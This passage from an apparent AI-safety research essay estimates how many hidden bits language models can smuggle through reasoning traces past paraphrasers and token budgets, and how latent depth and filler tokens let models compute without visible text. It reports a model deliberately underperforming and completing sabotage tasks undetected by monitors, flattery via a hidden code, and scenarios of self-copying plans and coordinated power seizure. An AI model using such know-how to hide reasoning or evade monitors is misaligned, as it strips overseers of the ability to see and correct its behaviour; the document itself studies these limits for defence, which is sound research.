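Current reasoning traces have less entropy than the answers of 2023, but still a substantial amount. Zhao and colleagues measured 22.9 million tokens of reasoning by QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and found an average entropy of 1.24 bits per token, well above the 0.10 to 0.27 bits of the search agent in the previous section. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the same model wrote about 14,000 tokens per trace. If the average held there too, each trace could carry at most about 17,500 bits.

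The figure also depends on which model's probabilities are used. The average entropy rose to about 1.9 bits when it was calculated from Qwen3-30B-A3B's probabilities for the same text. A monitor that used Qwen3's probabilities as its standard for normal writing would therefore allow more variation, and leave more room for hidden bits, than one that used QwQ's exact probabilities.

The rate after rewriting was higher in a newer test. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, had Claude Sonnet 4 hide three bits in each of a series of sentences based on a science-fiction novel. The decoder read 95.7% of the sentences correctly before rewriting and 54.8% afterwards, compared with 12.5% for guessing. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, that is about 39 bits per kilobyte before rewriting and 14 afterwards, the latter nearly five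 times the 2023 rate. The rate for reasoning traces may be quite different, because fiction leaves more room for added imagery than a mathematical derivation does, and because one family of models acted as encoder, rewriter and decoder.

Shportko also argues that a hidden message must make a text more complex and therefore easier to detect. A statistical score of how surprising the text is fell after rewriting in only 63% of cases, and some of the fall may come from the rewriter's style. The argument also concerns messages added to a finished text. A model that writes from scratch makes random choices anyway, and a code can use those choices without adding complexity.

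We can use these figures to update the 200-fold comparison. The table below gives the factor by which a budget alone would have to shorten the text to match the effect of rewriting, assuming four bytes per token.

| Text | Ceiling per kilobyte | If rewriting leaves 3 bits | If rewriting leaves 14 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, open-ended answers | 615 bits | 205 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning traces | 310 bits | 103 | 22 |
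| Search agent after training | 25 bits | 8 | 2 |

Rewriting has a smaller advantage over shortening when the text is predictable and the code is robust. The table probably exaggerates this effect for the search agent, because the rate after rewriting should also fall when a robust code has less entropy to use. Still, the factor of 200 applies to chat answers and codes from 2023, and the factor for current reasoning traces is more likely between 20 and 100.

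### Checking the random choices

Checking how the system picks its tokens can also reduce the carrying rate. Rinberg and colleagues studied a different threat, a hacked server that smuggles out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. They fix the random numbers used for sampling in advance and have a trusted machine replay the response. If the server chose other tokens to send a message, the replay will differ. For one model, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, again a cut of about 200-fold.

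Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches, and an attacker can hide data among these mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combined the evidence from many responses and detected every attacker who did not know the random numbers. Those attackers carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. Attackers who knew the random numbers could be more careful, and one carried 0.03 bits per token through 250 responses without raising an alarm. At that rate, a trace of 500 tokens would carry 15 bits.

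These checks don't restrict hidden reasoning. A model hides an intermediate result by giving a high probability to the word that stands for it, and an honest replay reproduces the same probabilities and the same word. Rinberg and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect against leaks that are part of the model's intended behaviour.

### Information in the content

A rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves anything the writer has hidden in the choice of what to say. Anwar and colleagues tested this with six codes that each hid one bit, the applicant's nationality, in a summary of a loan application. Two codes used layout, two used wording or grammar, and two used content, such as a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts. A mild rewriter fully removed only one of the six codes. With the other five, the decoder still identified the nationality correctly 84% to 100%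 of the time.

A more aggressive rewriter reduced the decoder's accuracy to 74% or less for the codes in layout, wording and grammar, close to the roughly 70% achievable from the applicants' finances alone. For the two codes in content, accuracy stayed at 95% and 100%. The aggressive rewriter also damaged relevant facts in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. In one, it turned annual expenses into monthly ones. Anwar and colleagues planted these codes deliberately, and they accept that codes that arise in training may be less tidy and easier to remove.

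The same weakness affects tests that use rewriting to look for hidden reasoning. Anthropic has trained some copies of a base model on a stronger model's original traces and others on rewritten versions, then compared how well the copies perform. Anwar and colleagues object that equal performance could mean either that the traces contained no hidden code or that the code survived the rewriting. Worse performance with the rewritten traces could mean either that the rewriter removed a hidden code or that it damaged the honest reasoning.

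Reasoning traces also involve choices of content, especially at the high-entropy branching points that Wang and colleagues found. A rewriter can replace the word "however", but it can't remove the change of direction that the word marks without altering the argument.

In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) tested with four open models whether a message can be hidden in the kinds of reasoning steps a trace uses. Each trace carried an average of 4.4 to 6.4 bits before losses. After ordinary rewriting, a decoder recovered the complete message from 89–99% of traces on graduate-level science questions and 30–86% on mathematics problems. A comparable code based on wording did worse with every model on both sets of questions. The hidden message hardly affected the final answers.

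Rewriting worked much better when the rewriter knew which feature of the reasoning carried the message and was told to remove it. On the science questions, the share of messages the decoder fully recovered fell by 58 to 72 percentage points in the three models tested. Applying Roger and Greenblatt's formula to the average message length gives a fall from around 4 bits per trace to between 0.2 and 0.9 bits.

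Zhou and May tried this defence against only one carrier on one set of questions, and they told the rewriter what to look for. An overseer who doesn't know the carrier would have to remove many kinds of reasoning step, including some that help the model reach the right answer. The models also added random messages to traces they had already finished, so the experiment tested hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning, and it did not test whether a monitor would notice anything odd. Still, 2 bits per answer is not a general limit on what survives ordinary rewriting, because about twice as much got through in these tests. Zhou and May did not try to find the highest rate that such a code could reach.

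## How many bits a hidden computation needs

An overseer who knows the carrying rate knows how much a model can hide in a trace. To judge a token budget, the overseer also has to know how much a hidden computation must store, which is the subject of the third premise. A hidden computation can require very little storage, because the model has to hide only the results that one forward pass needs from another and does the rest of the work in its activations.

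### Steps, states and writes

A serial computation is a chain of steps, each of which turns one state into the next. The state is whatever the model needs from earlier steps to continue. When a person adds up a long column of figures, the state is the running total and their place in the column. The figures aren't part of the state because the person can look back at them on the page, just as a model can reread its prompt at any time.

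*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the whole written text as the state of the computation, but most of an ordinary trace is not state in this narrower sense. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) cut traces for multiplication and similar problems down to their intermediate results and packed each result into one token that held a list of numbers instead of a word. The model kept most of its ability to solve the problems.

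Suppose a model can do k steps of a hidden computation in one forward pass, and storing the state takes b bits. The trace has n tokens and a carrying rate of r hidden bits per token. Starting from the prompt, the model can do k steps before it has to store the state. A later pass reads the state and does another k steps. With W writes, the model gets through at most k(W + 1) steps. The trace holds rn hidden bits and each write uses b of them, so W is at most rn/b. W can't exceed n either, even if one token could hold several states, because each pass produces only one token. This gives

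hidden steps ≤ k × (W + 1), where W ≤ rn/b and W ≤ n.

Conversely, a computation of S steps needs at least S/k − 1 writes, rounded up, and each write needs b hidden bits. The earlier model, which does 60 steps per pass, needs three writes to do 200 steps. If its state takes 10 bits, that comes to 30 hidden bits, or 300 tokens at a tenth of a bit per token.

The inequality assumes b is the smallest number of bits that can represent the state. If some states are much more common than others, a good code uses fewer bits on average. A model can also store part of the state and guess the rest, but each guessed bit halves its chance of being right.

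Because the trace is permanent, the model can also save bits by writing only what has changed. Writing out a chess position square by square takes up to 237 bits, since each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece. An ordinary move takes about 16 bits if the model records the piece, the square it left and the square it reached. A later pass can find out what stands on a square by looking up the latest move that mentions it. Leaving out the piece would save nearly four more bits per move, but the later pass would then have to trace each piece back through the game. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that following a game from pairs of squares alone belongs to the same hard class as the shell game described below.

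Some of the state may not need to be hidden. A trace about how to secure a server might openly list the weaknesses that a hidden plan to attack it would use. The hidden part then has to contain only what the visible text leaves out, so b can be far smaller than the plan's full state.

The inequality also overestimates how much hidden computation the model can do, because it assumes that each forward pass can be devoted entirely to that computation. The pass must also decode the previous state, encode the new one and continue the cover text. Schulz and colleagues suspect that hidden reasoning is hard to learn because the model must do all of this at once. So k should count only the hidden steps a pass can do in addition to these tasks.

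### Three small tasks

Schulz and colleagues gave their models hidden tasks with very small states. In the parity task, each instruction in a list says whether to flip a switch or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether the switch ends up on or off, so the state is one bit. In the second task, the model adds up numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3. The remainder has three possible values, which takes log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits. The third task is a shell game in which a ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to find the ball. The ball's position takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits.

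Their longest parity task had 24 steps, and the table below uses that length for all three. It shows how many hidden bits the model needs if it has to store the state after every step, and how many it needs if it can do eight steps per pass. The model doesn't have to store the result of the last step because that result goes into the answer.

| Task | Bits per state | 24 steps, one per pass | 24 steps, eight per pass |
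|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 23 | 2 |
| Running sum modulo 3 | 1.58 | 36 | 3.2 |
| Shell game with five cups | 2.32 | 53 | 4.6 |

For parity and the running sum, a model could in principle manage without hidden bits. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the model can count them and check whether the total is even, without tracking the switch after each flip. The remainder modulo 3 likewise depends only on how often each number occurs. A transformer can count over a whole prompt in parallel, and these tasks are in TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if its gates can count. A single forward pass can solve only problems in this class.

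The shell game is serial with five cups because their shuffles can imitate logic. Order matters with four cups too, but that game is still in TC⁰. Suppose the moves are shuffle A, shuffle B, the reverse of A, then the reverse of B, where A and its reverse take place only if one condition holds, and B and its reverse only if another does. If either condition fails, the moves cancel and every cup returns to its place. If both hold, a suitable pair of shuffles leaves some cups displaced, so the final arrangement shows whether both conditions were true. With five cups, these displacements can serve as A and B in a larger construction, and this step can be repeated indefinitely, whereas with four or fewer the set of possible displacements shrinks at each level until no cup moves.

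David Barrington proved in 1989 that following a series of five-cup shuffles is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a series can therefore encode a logical formula of any depth. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to videos of the shell game with five or more cups.

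Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow shell games of every length in one pass. But their belief is a conjecture, and Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

An overseer also needs to know how often a task is hard. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that a fixed-depth circuit fails on some inputs from tasks that it fails on typical inputs. If a task is serial only in rare cases, a model can do it almost every time without writing anything, so a token budget hardly matters. Five-cup shuffles are serial on typical inputs. If the conjecture holds, no fixed-depth circuit can find the full arrangement for long enough random sequences noticeably more often than guessing would. The paper's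 theorems apply however the model was trained and whether or not its trace is readable, so they cover hidden state as well as open reasoning.

### Where the inequality fails

The weakest part of the inequality is k, which depends on the task as well as the model. The example of 60 steps in 60 layers assumed that each step depends on the result of the previous one. Parity doesn't require this, so k has no fixed limit in principle, and the computation may need no writes at any length.

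Even in the shell game, a model can save layers by regrouping the moves. It can merge neighboring moves in pairs, all at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Each level halves the number of moves. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the activations of models trained on shuffles and found this tree-like method, sometimes combined with a shortcut based on parity. They found no evidence that the models went through the moves one by one.

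*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ S⌉ + 5 layers can follow S steps in one pass (the brackets mean rounding up). By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps and 80 layers for about 262,000. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 for the same depths, apparently because it leaves out the rounding. He et al. found that small trained transformers could follow five-cup shuffles without writing anything down for about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

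These differences greatly affect how many hidden bits a task needs. A shell game of 200 moves takes 24 writes and 56 hidden bits if k is 8. If k is 110, one write of 2.3 bits is enough. An 80-layer model that used Merrill and Sabharwal's method would need no hidden bits.

The same regrouping works for a simple form of planning, deciding whether a network contains a route from one point to another. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction solves this for up to 128 points with 32 layers. But it needs a blank token for every combination of three points, about 2.1 million in total, to give the model enough room to work in parallel. A limit on the total length of prompt and trace could block this method even though the blank tokens carry no information.

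Some problems probably cannot be regrouped at all, such as evaluating a general logic circuit or drawing all the conclusions from a set of if-then rules. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically cannot solve these problems, unless every problem solvable in polynomial time can also be solved very fast in parallel. The inequality is most useful for such tasks, because adding a few layers should not raise k so much.

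Trained models often fail to learn the parallel method that theory allows. In tests by He and colleagues, the shuffles came from a group of the same size as the five-cup one but with a simpler structure, which puts the task in TC⁰. Without a written chain, the models were right on only a quarter of sequences of 128 shuffles. Schulz and colleagues' strongest model, GPT-5.5, did no better than chance on 24-step parity when it had to answer immediately. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) concludes that results about what transformers can express do not account for what they learn to do on longer inputs.

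Models can also fail to space out their writes. By the inequality, a model that can follow 30 moves in a pass should be able to write its state only after every 30th move. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write only some of the running results, so that each pass had to combine several moves. These models did no better than guessing, and only models that wrote every result solved the task. A model that can't skip results would need b bits for every step, many times more than its performance without a trace suggests.

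The theorems also don't give a value of k for a real model, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a transformer with L layers fails to apply L functions in sequence once the input is long enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) observes that no realistic input is that long. Even for two layers, with 32 attention heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the formula requires a prompt length that takes more than 1,200 digits to write out. An overseer who wants to use the inequality has to measure k on the specific model and task.

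### A harmful inference in four bits

An unwanted inference can need few hidden bits, as Roger and Greenblatt's election-year experiment shows. In it, a model inferred users' politics to flatter them. A user might say that they were born in 1950 and disliked the president elected when they were 22. The model has to add 22 to 1950, recall that a Republican won in 1972, and conclude that the user is probably liberal. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not do all of this reliably in one pass.

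Roger and Greenblatt trained four versions of the model on 2,000 examples each. The first answered immediately, and the second wrote out its reasoning openly. The third began with whichever of the 18 bland sentences stood for the right election year, and the fourth began with one of those sentences picked at random. The researchers supplied the right openings when training the third version, but in the test it had to choose and write the opening itself.

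The version that answered at once gave the user's preferred answer 54% of the time, and the version with the coded opening did so 80% of the time. Random openings did no better than answering at once, so the extra tokens or a thoughtful-sounding start alone can't explain the gain. The 80% is an average over six training runs, including two in which the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

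The code needed at most 4.2 bits, which it carried in an opening sentence of about a dozen words, at a modest rate of roughly a third of a bit per token. No practical token budget would rule it out, since an honest answer could easily begin with a sentence that long.

The model could have stored fewer bits, because the right answer depends on the election year only through the winner's party, which is a single bit. A model that could do the addition and recall the winner in one pass could store the party instead of the year. Doing more work per pass can therefore reduce the size of each write as well as the number of writes. The earlier formula for the minimum, log₂(s/g), gives even less, 0.57 bits for a rise in accuracy from 54% to 80%, because guessing on a two-way question is already right about half the time.

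The experiment is still weak evidence about harder cases. It involved one write and one read, and the researchers designed the code and taught it to the model by example. Flattery is a mild harm, and a person could make the whole inference in a few seconds.

### Budgets set against these needs

The table below shows how many hidden bits fit in three token budgets and how many times, at most, those bits could store the state of each task described so far. It uses the ceiling for Llama-2's unaltered answers, about 2.5 bits per token, and the 0.012 bits per token that remained after rewriting in Roger and Greenblatt's tests. The last column is for a hypothetical computation with a 100-bit state.

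| Token budget | Hidden bits | Parity | Sum modulo 3 | Five cups | Election year | 100-bit state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, unaltered | 1,250 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 299 | 12 |
| 5,000, unaltered | 12,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,997 | 125 |
| 50,000, unaltered | 125,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 29,976 | 1,250 |
| 500, rewritten | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5,000, rewritten | 60 | 60 | 37 | 25 | 14 | 0 |
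| 50,000, rewritten | 600 | 600 | 378 | 258 | 143 | 6 |

Without rewriting, the number of forward passes limits computations with the three smallest states, because each token could hold more than one such state. A budget of 500 tokens would still let the model write the state 500 times. Even at the 1.24 bits per token that Zhao and colleagues measured in QwQ-32B's reasoning, 500 tokens could store the ball's position 267 times. A budget alone would have to be below 24 tokens to block a 200-move shell game with k at 8.

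With rewriting, the same game would need about 4,600 tokens, so a cap of 4,000 would block it and still leave room for a good deal of legitimate reasoning. This holds only if the rewriter changes each write before the model reads it back. The estimate also assumes the 2023 rate of 3 bits per kilobyte. At the 14 bits per kilobyte that survived in Shportko's test, the game would fit into about 1,000 tokens.

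Large states are much easier to block. A 500-token trace can store 100 bits only 12 times without rewriting, and even a 50,000-token trace can store them only six times with rewriting. A budget is therefore most promising against computations that must store many facts at once and cannot write them openly in the text.

### What planning and deception would need

Nobody has measured how many hidden bits a model needs to plan a complex action or to deceive its overseers strategically. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simpler than the reasoning a misaligned model would have to hide, such as a plan to copy itself to another computer. A study by He and colleagues found that erasing the traces of four open models lowered their scores on mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. This confirms that realistic problems can require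 a trace, but it does not show how many bits of the trace the models used.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of tokens needed to find a route through a network. The bound applies to a simplified model of a transformer that can pass only a fixed amount of information between parts of its input, and it grows in proportion to the number of connections in the network. The proof doesn't give the constant of proportionality, and the bound is in tokens rather than hidden bits. It may overstate how much a real transformer has to write, because the simplified model also needs a long trace to find the majority in a list of votes, which a real transformer can do by counting in parallel.

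Roger and Greenblatt proposed measuring directly how many bits a dangerous task requires. Developers would train models to do the task while exchanging as few bits as possible, and look for an amount at which the models still fail. In their example, models exchange a million bits over three days and do not find a way to break into a secure operating system. They also suggested calculating a limit from how much a model can read at once. If a model can read at most 100 kilobytes at once and rewriting leaves 2 hidden bits per kilobyte, it can never read more than 200 hidden bits together. They argue that this would prevent attacks that rely on a software flaw too complicated to explain in 200 bits. Both examples are hypothetical and concern knowledge that models pass on over a long period. A plan within a single trace might need fewer bits, because the model can take much of what it needs from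 the prompt and its own training.

In the online discussion of Roger and Greenblatt's work, Roger suggested human thought as the best available guide to the number of serial steps. Because neurons fire in about a millisecond, he compared one forward pass of a 2023 model to half a second of human thinking, and he said he would be surprised if a pass of a future transformer matched more than about ten seconds. A plan that takes a person an hour would then need about 7,200 passes at half a second each, or 360 at ten seconds each. That comes to 720,000 or 36,000 hidden bits if the state holds 100 bits, and 72,000 or 3,600 if it holds 10.

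A limit of 5,000 unaltered tokens, which can hold 12,500 hidden bits, would block the first three of these four cases. Rewriting the trace would block all four, even at 50,000 tokens. But the comparison with neurons is very rough, the state sizes are guesses, and an honest trace on a related subject might openly contain most of the state.

Other dangers need almost no hidden bits. Roger and Greenblatt warn that a single bit may be enough for several AI systems to coordinate a sudden seizure of power, if they only have to agree on when to act. They also describe a model that uses a short trace to think about its overseer and how to behave during training. They did not try to defend against this case, because rewriting a few tokens at a time looks difficult.

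## Computation that needs no hidden bits

The fourth premise of the case for a token budget is that the model cannot get around the limit on hidden bits. Latent computation is one way to do so, because it happens in the activations and never appears in the text. A budget can restrict latent computation only as far as it depends on tokens.

### Depth and width

A standard transformer has two resources for latent computation, depth and width. Depth is the number of layers a forward pass can use one after another. Width is the number of token positions the model can use. Later positions can read the cached activations of earlier ones, so the model can do a different piece of work at each position and collect the results afterwards.

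Suppose a prompt lists 12 numbers and the model has to find out whether any three of them add up to zero. The list contains 66 pairs. At each of the next 66 positions, the lower layers could add up one pair and check whether the list also contains a third number that brings the total to zero. At the last position, a higher layer could then check whether any of the 66 pairs succeeded. This takes few layers because the checks on the pairs don't depend on one another. The tokens at those positions could form a paragraph about an unrelated subject, since the model doesn't record anything in them.

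Such a paragraph contains nothing for a monitor to find. Rewriting it doesn't help either, because the model can do the same computation at the positions of the new text. Capping the trace's length leaves fewer positions, but the model can also use positions in the prompt, which the cap doesn't affect. Computation at each position can use only what comes before it, so the prompt's positions are most useful when the question comes early.

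### Filler tokens

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether transformers can use width without writing anything meaningful. They trained small models to produce a row of dots before answering a version of the three-number problem. With the dots, the models solved problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The dots were identical, so they held no information about the intermediate steps. But the models learned to use them only with very specific training, and commercial models of the time generally gained nothing from such filler tokens.

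Newer models can use filler tokens without being taught to. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. When testers appended the numbers from 1 to 100 to the prompt, its accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. Appending the numbers up to 500 raised it by 12.4 points, and continuing to 1,000 brought no further gain. The effect depends on the task. The gain was below 4 points on graduate-level science questions, and ten filler tokens lowered the score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

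If tokens in a trace work as well as tokens in the prompt, a budget does little to limit this kind of computation. Most of the gain in mathematics came from the first 100 tokens, and any useful budget would have to allow more than that.

Filler tokens cannot add depth, however. Their content doesn't depend on any earlier result, so the model could process them all together with the prompt, and information would still pass through the layers only once. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore stays within TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow parallel circuits can solve, even if the number of filler tokens grows as a polynomial in the length of the prompt. Filler tokens help a model search through many independent cases but, if the usual conjecture is right, don't help it follow five-cup shell games of unlimited length.

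Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that planning may also need depth. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of planning in which each action changes the situation for the next. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass. This is a worst-case result about large problems, so such a network might still manage short or easy plans.

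### Measuring depth between tokens

The number of layers is a rough measure of depth, because some kinds of layer do more serial work than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break a network down into elementary operations, or gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a network f is then

depth(f) = the smallest value, over all allowed circuits that compute f, of the longest path from input to output.

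The number of gates in an allowed circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of network parameters. Without this limit, a huge lookup table could replace a deep network and make it look shallow.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read. In a standard language model, these are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points.

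Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. For example, a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output can be computed in nine steps. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies the function. This takes four steps, because the multiplications can happen at the same time and the addition takes two steps, one to add the products in pairs and one to add the two sums. The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition.

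Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n steps, which explains why the length of the text matters so little. A transformer combines information from all earlier positions, but doubling the number of positions adds only one step to each of these sums. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the total number of tokens, including the prompt.

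| Tokens in prompt and trace | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 131,072 | 11,662 |
| 8,192 | 11,582 |
| 1,024 | 11,522 |
| 1 | 11,322 |

Cutting T from 131,072 tokens to 1,024 lowers the bound by only 140, or 1.2%. The reduction is even smaller if the prompt is long. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, cutting the trace from 8,000 tokens to 500 lowers the bound by about 52. A token budget limits how many times the model can write something and read it back, but it hardly affects how much serial work the model can do each time.

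For a computation whose steps cannot be regrouped, k, the number of hidden steps a model can do per pass, should be far below the bound of 11,000. A single step of reasoning may take many elementary operations, and the model may never have learned to use all its depth.

Depth doesn't always increase with model size either. Using an automatic calculator that overestimates depth by about 28%, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B but only 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters. The larger design had 28 layers and used only some of its weights for each token.

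### Redwood's variant and latent reasoning

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a variant of this measure and posted an early version on its blog in September 2026. In the later paper, Sheffield and colleagues define "NLS depth", the longest path between points that meet their criteria for readable tokens. They allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a gate, and they fix the maximum size of the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer the result is roughly

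NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations passed from layer to layer at each position, and S is the number of tokens.

A model with 60 layers and 8,192 activations per position has an NLS depth of 5,160 at 131,072 tokens and 4,740 at 1,024 tokens, a reduction of 8%. This is larger than the reduction for Gemma 3 27B, partly because this formula assumes that every layer reads from the whole text, whereas many current models restrict most layers to part of it.

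Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning that had an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They expect depth to grow slowly as long as developers keep to the standard design.

NLS depth doesn't measure how well a model uses its layers. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a training method that teaches a model to combine several written steps into one forward pass, which raises k but leaves NLS depth unchanged. A strong length penalty could have a similar effect, since it rewards a model for doing steps in its activations instead of writing them down. A developer who shortens traces this way could end up with a model that writes fewer tokens and also needs fewer hidden bits.

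Other designs increase the depth itself. In a looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer, running through the whole stack four times gives four times the depth. However, a developer could instead replace 120 separate layers with two runs through 60, which leaves the depth about the same. In a more radical variant, the loops share one cache, so depth grows with every token.

COCONUT, a latent-reasoning method from Meta, feeds the activations from the model's last layer back into its first layer in place of a written token. After 1,000 such steps, the computation is 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. With 8,192 activations of 16 bits each, the model can pass on up to 131,072 bits per step, compared with about 17 for a token. Because the activations carry this information directly, the model doesn't need to encode it in innocent-looking text.

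| Design | Depth between readable tokens | Effect of a token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One forward pass | Fewer rounds, almost the same depth |
| Looped transformer with R runs per token | R times as much | Fewer rounds, almost the same depth |
| Latent reasoning with m steps | m times as much | Limits depth only if latent steps count as tokens |
| Memory that stores activations between tasks | No limit set by the length of the trace | Does not limit depth |

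Researchers may be able to read some of these activations. Sheffield and colleagues mention work at Google DeepMind that could often read the activations of DiffusionGemma, a model that refines many tokens at once and passes on activations alongside them. But they doubt that these methods can fully replace a written trace, and they expect the methods to become less effective as models grow.

### How far ability without a trace has grown

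A model's depth limits how much it can compute without writing. Researchers measure what models can do within that limit by making them answer immediately and noting how long people need for the problems they solve. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could solve mathematics problems that take people 3.5 minutes, with 50% reliability. This time horizon had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, for a median participant in the AIME competition, and Greenblatt notes that real measurements would be better.

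Models' ability to solve problems without written working has since risen much faster than that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest results on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

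At Greenblatt's rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years. Astra came out less than nine months after his post. The comparison is rough, because the two scales refer to different students and both rely on estimates of difficulty.

Human minutes also don't translate directly into k. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model may recognise the type of problem and know a shortcut. A chain of lookups, where each result gives the next place to look, tests serial steps more directly. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, whereas GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was right 63% of the time. Yet Astra solved only 15% of a set of KenKen puzzles, which are number grids that people usually fill in by successive eliminations. An overseer therefore can't infer k for one task from a model's success at another.

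Part of the growth comes from ordinary improvements in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers track pretraining with perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), from OpenAI, reports that models with lower perplexity before further training tend to reason better without a trace, and that some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Pachocki and colleagues call the ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

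draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence for the same link and wants all leading developers to publish how the two measures relate in their models. Lower perplexity is a normal result of building a better model. Developers should therefore expect k to rise even if they keep the standard design and never try to reduce written reasoning.

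### The dispute over Astra's architecture

It is still unclear how much of Astra's gain came from pretraining and how much from a change in design. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) describes safety experts' concern that the model writes out less of its reasoning. According to press reports, Astra is a looped transformer. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that Astra thinks in a hidden layer. The company said the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not intentionally.

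Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, who put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, also co-authored Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper. That paper asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

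Doubling the depth at most doubles k if the steps cannot be regrouped, but it may raise k far more if they can. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 steps, and 64 layers are enough for 16,384. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained on five-cup shuffles gained less, but each doubling of their layers still almost quadrupled the number of moves they could follow. Pachocki's figure rules out the thousandfold increase that unrestricted latent reasoning would allow, but it doesn't show that k has stayed within a factor of two.

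Astra's safety tests suggest that latent computation may already be enough for some kinds of evasion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of hidden reasoning in Astra's traces. But when testers pushed the model to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. AISI similarly still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour requires long reasoning.

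### How a larger k changes a safe budget

The table below applies the inequality from the previous section to 200 dependent steps with a 10-bit state. It shows how many tokens the hidden bits would need at 1.24 bits per token, the rate measured in QwQ-32B's reasoning, and at 0.012 bits per token, the rate that survived rewriting in Roger and Greenblatt's tests.

| Steps per pass (k) | Writes | Hidden bits | Tokens, unaltered | Tokens, rewritten |
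|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 240 | 194 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 9 | 90 | 73 | 7,500 |
| 50 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 834 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

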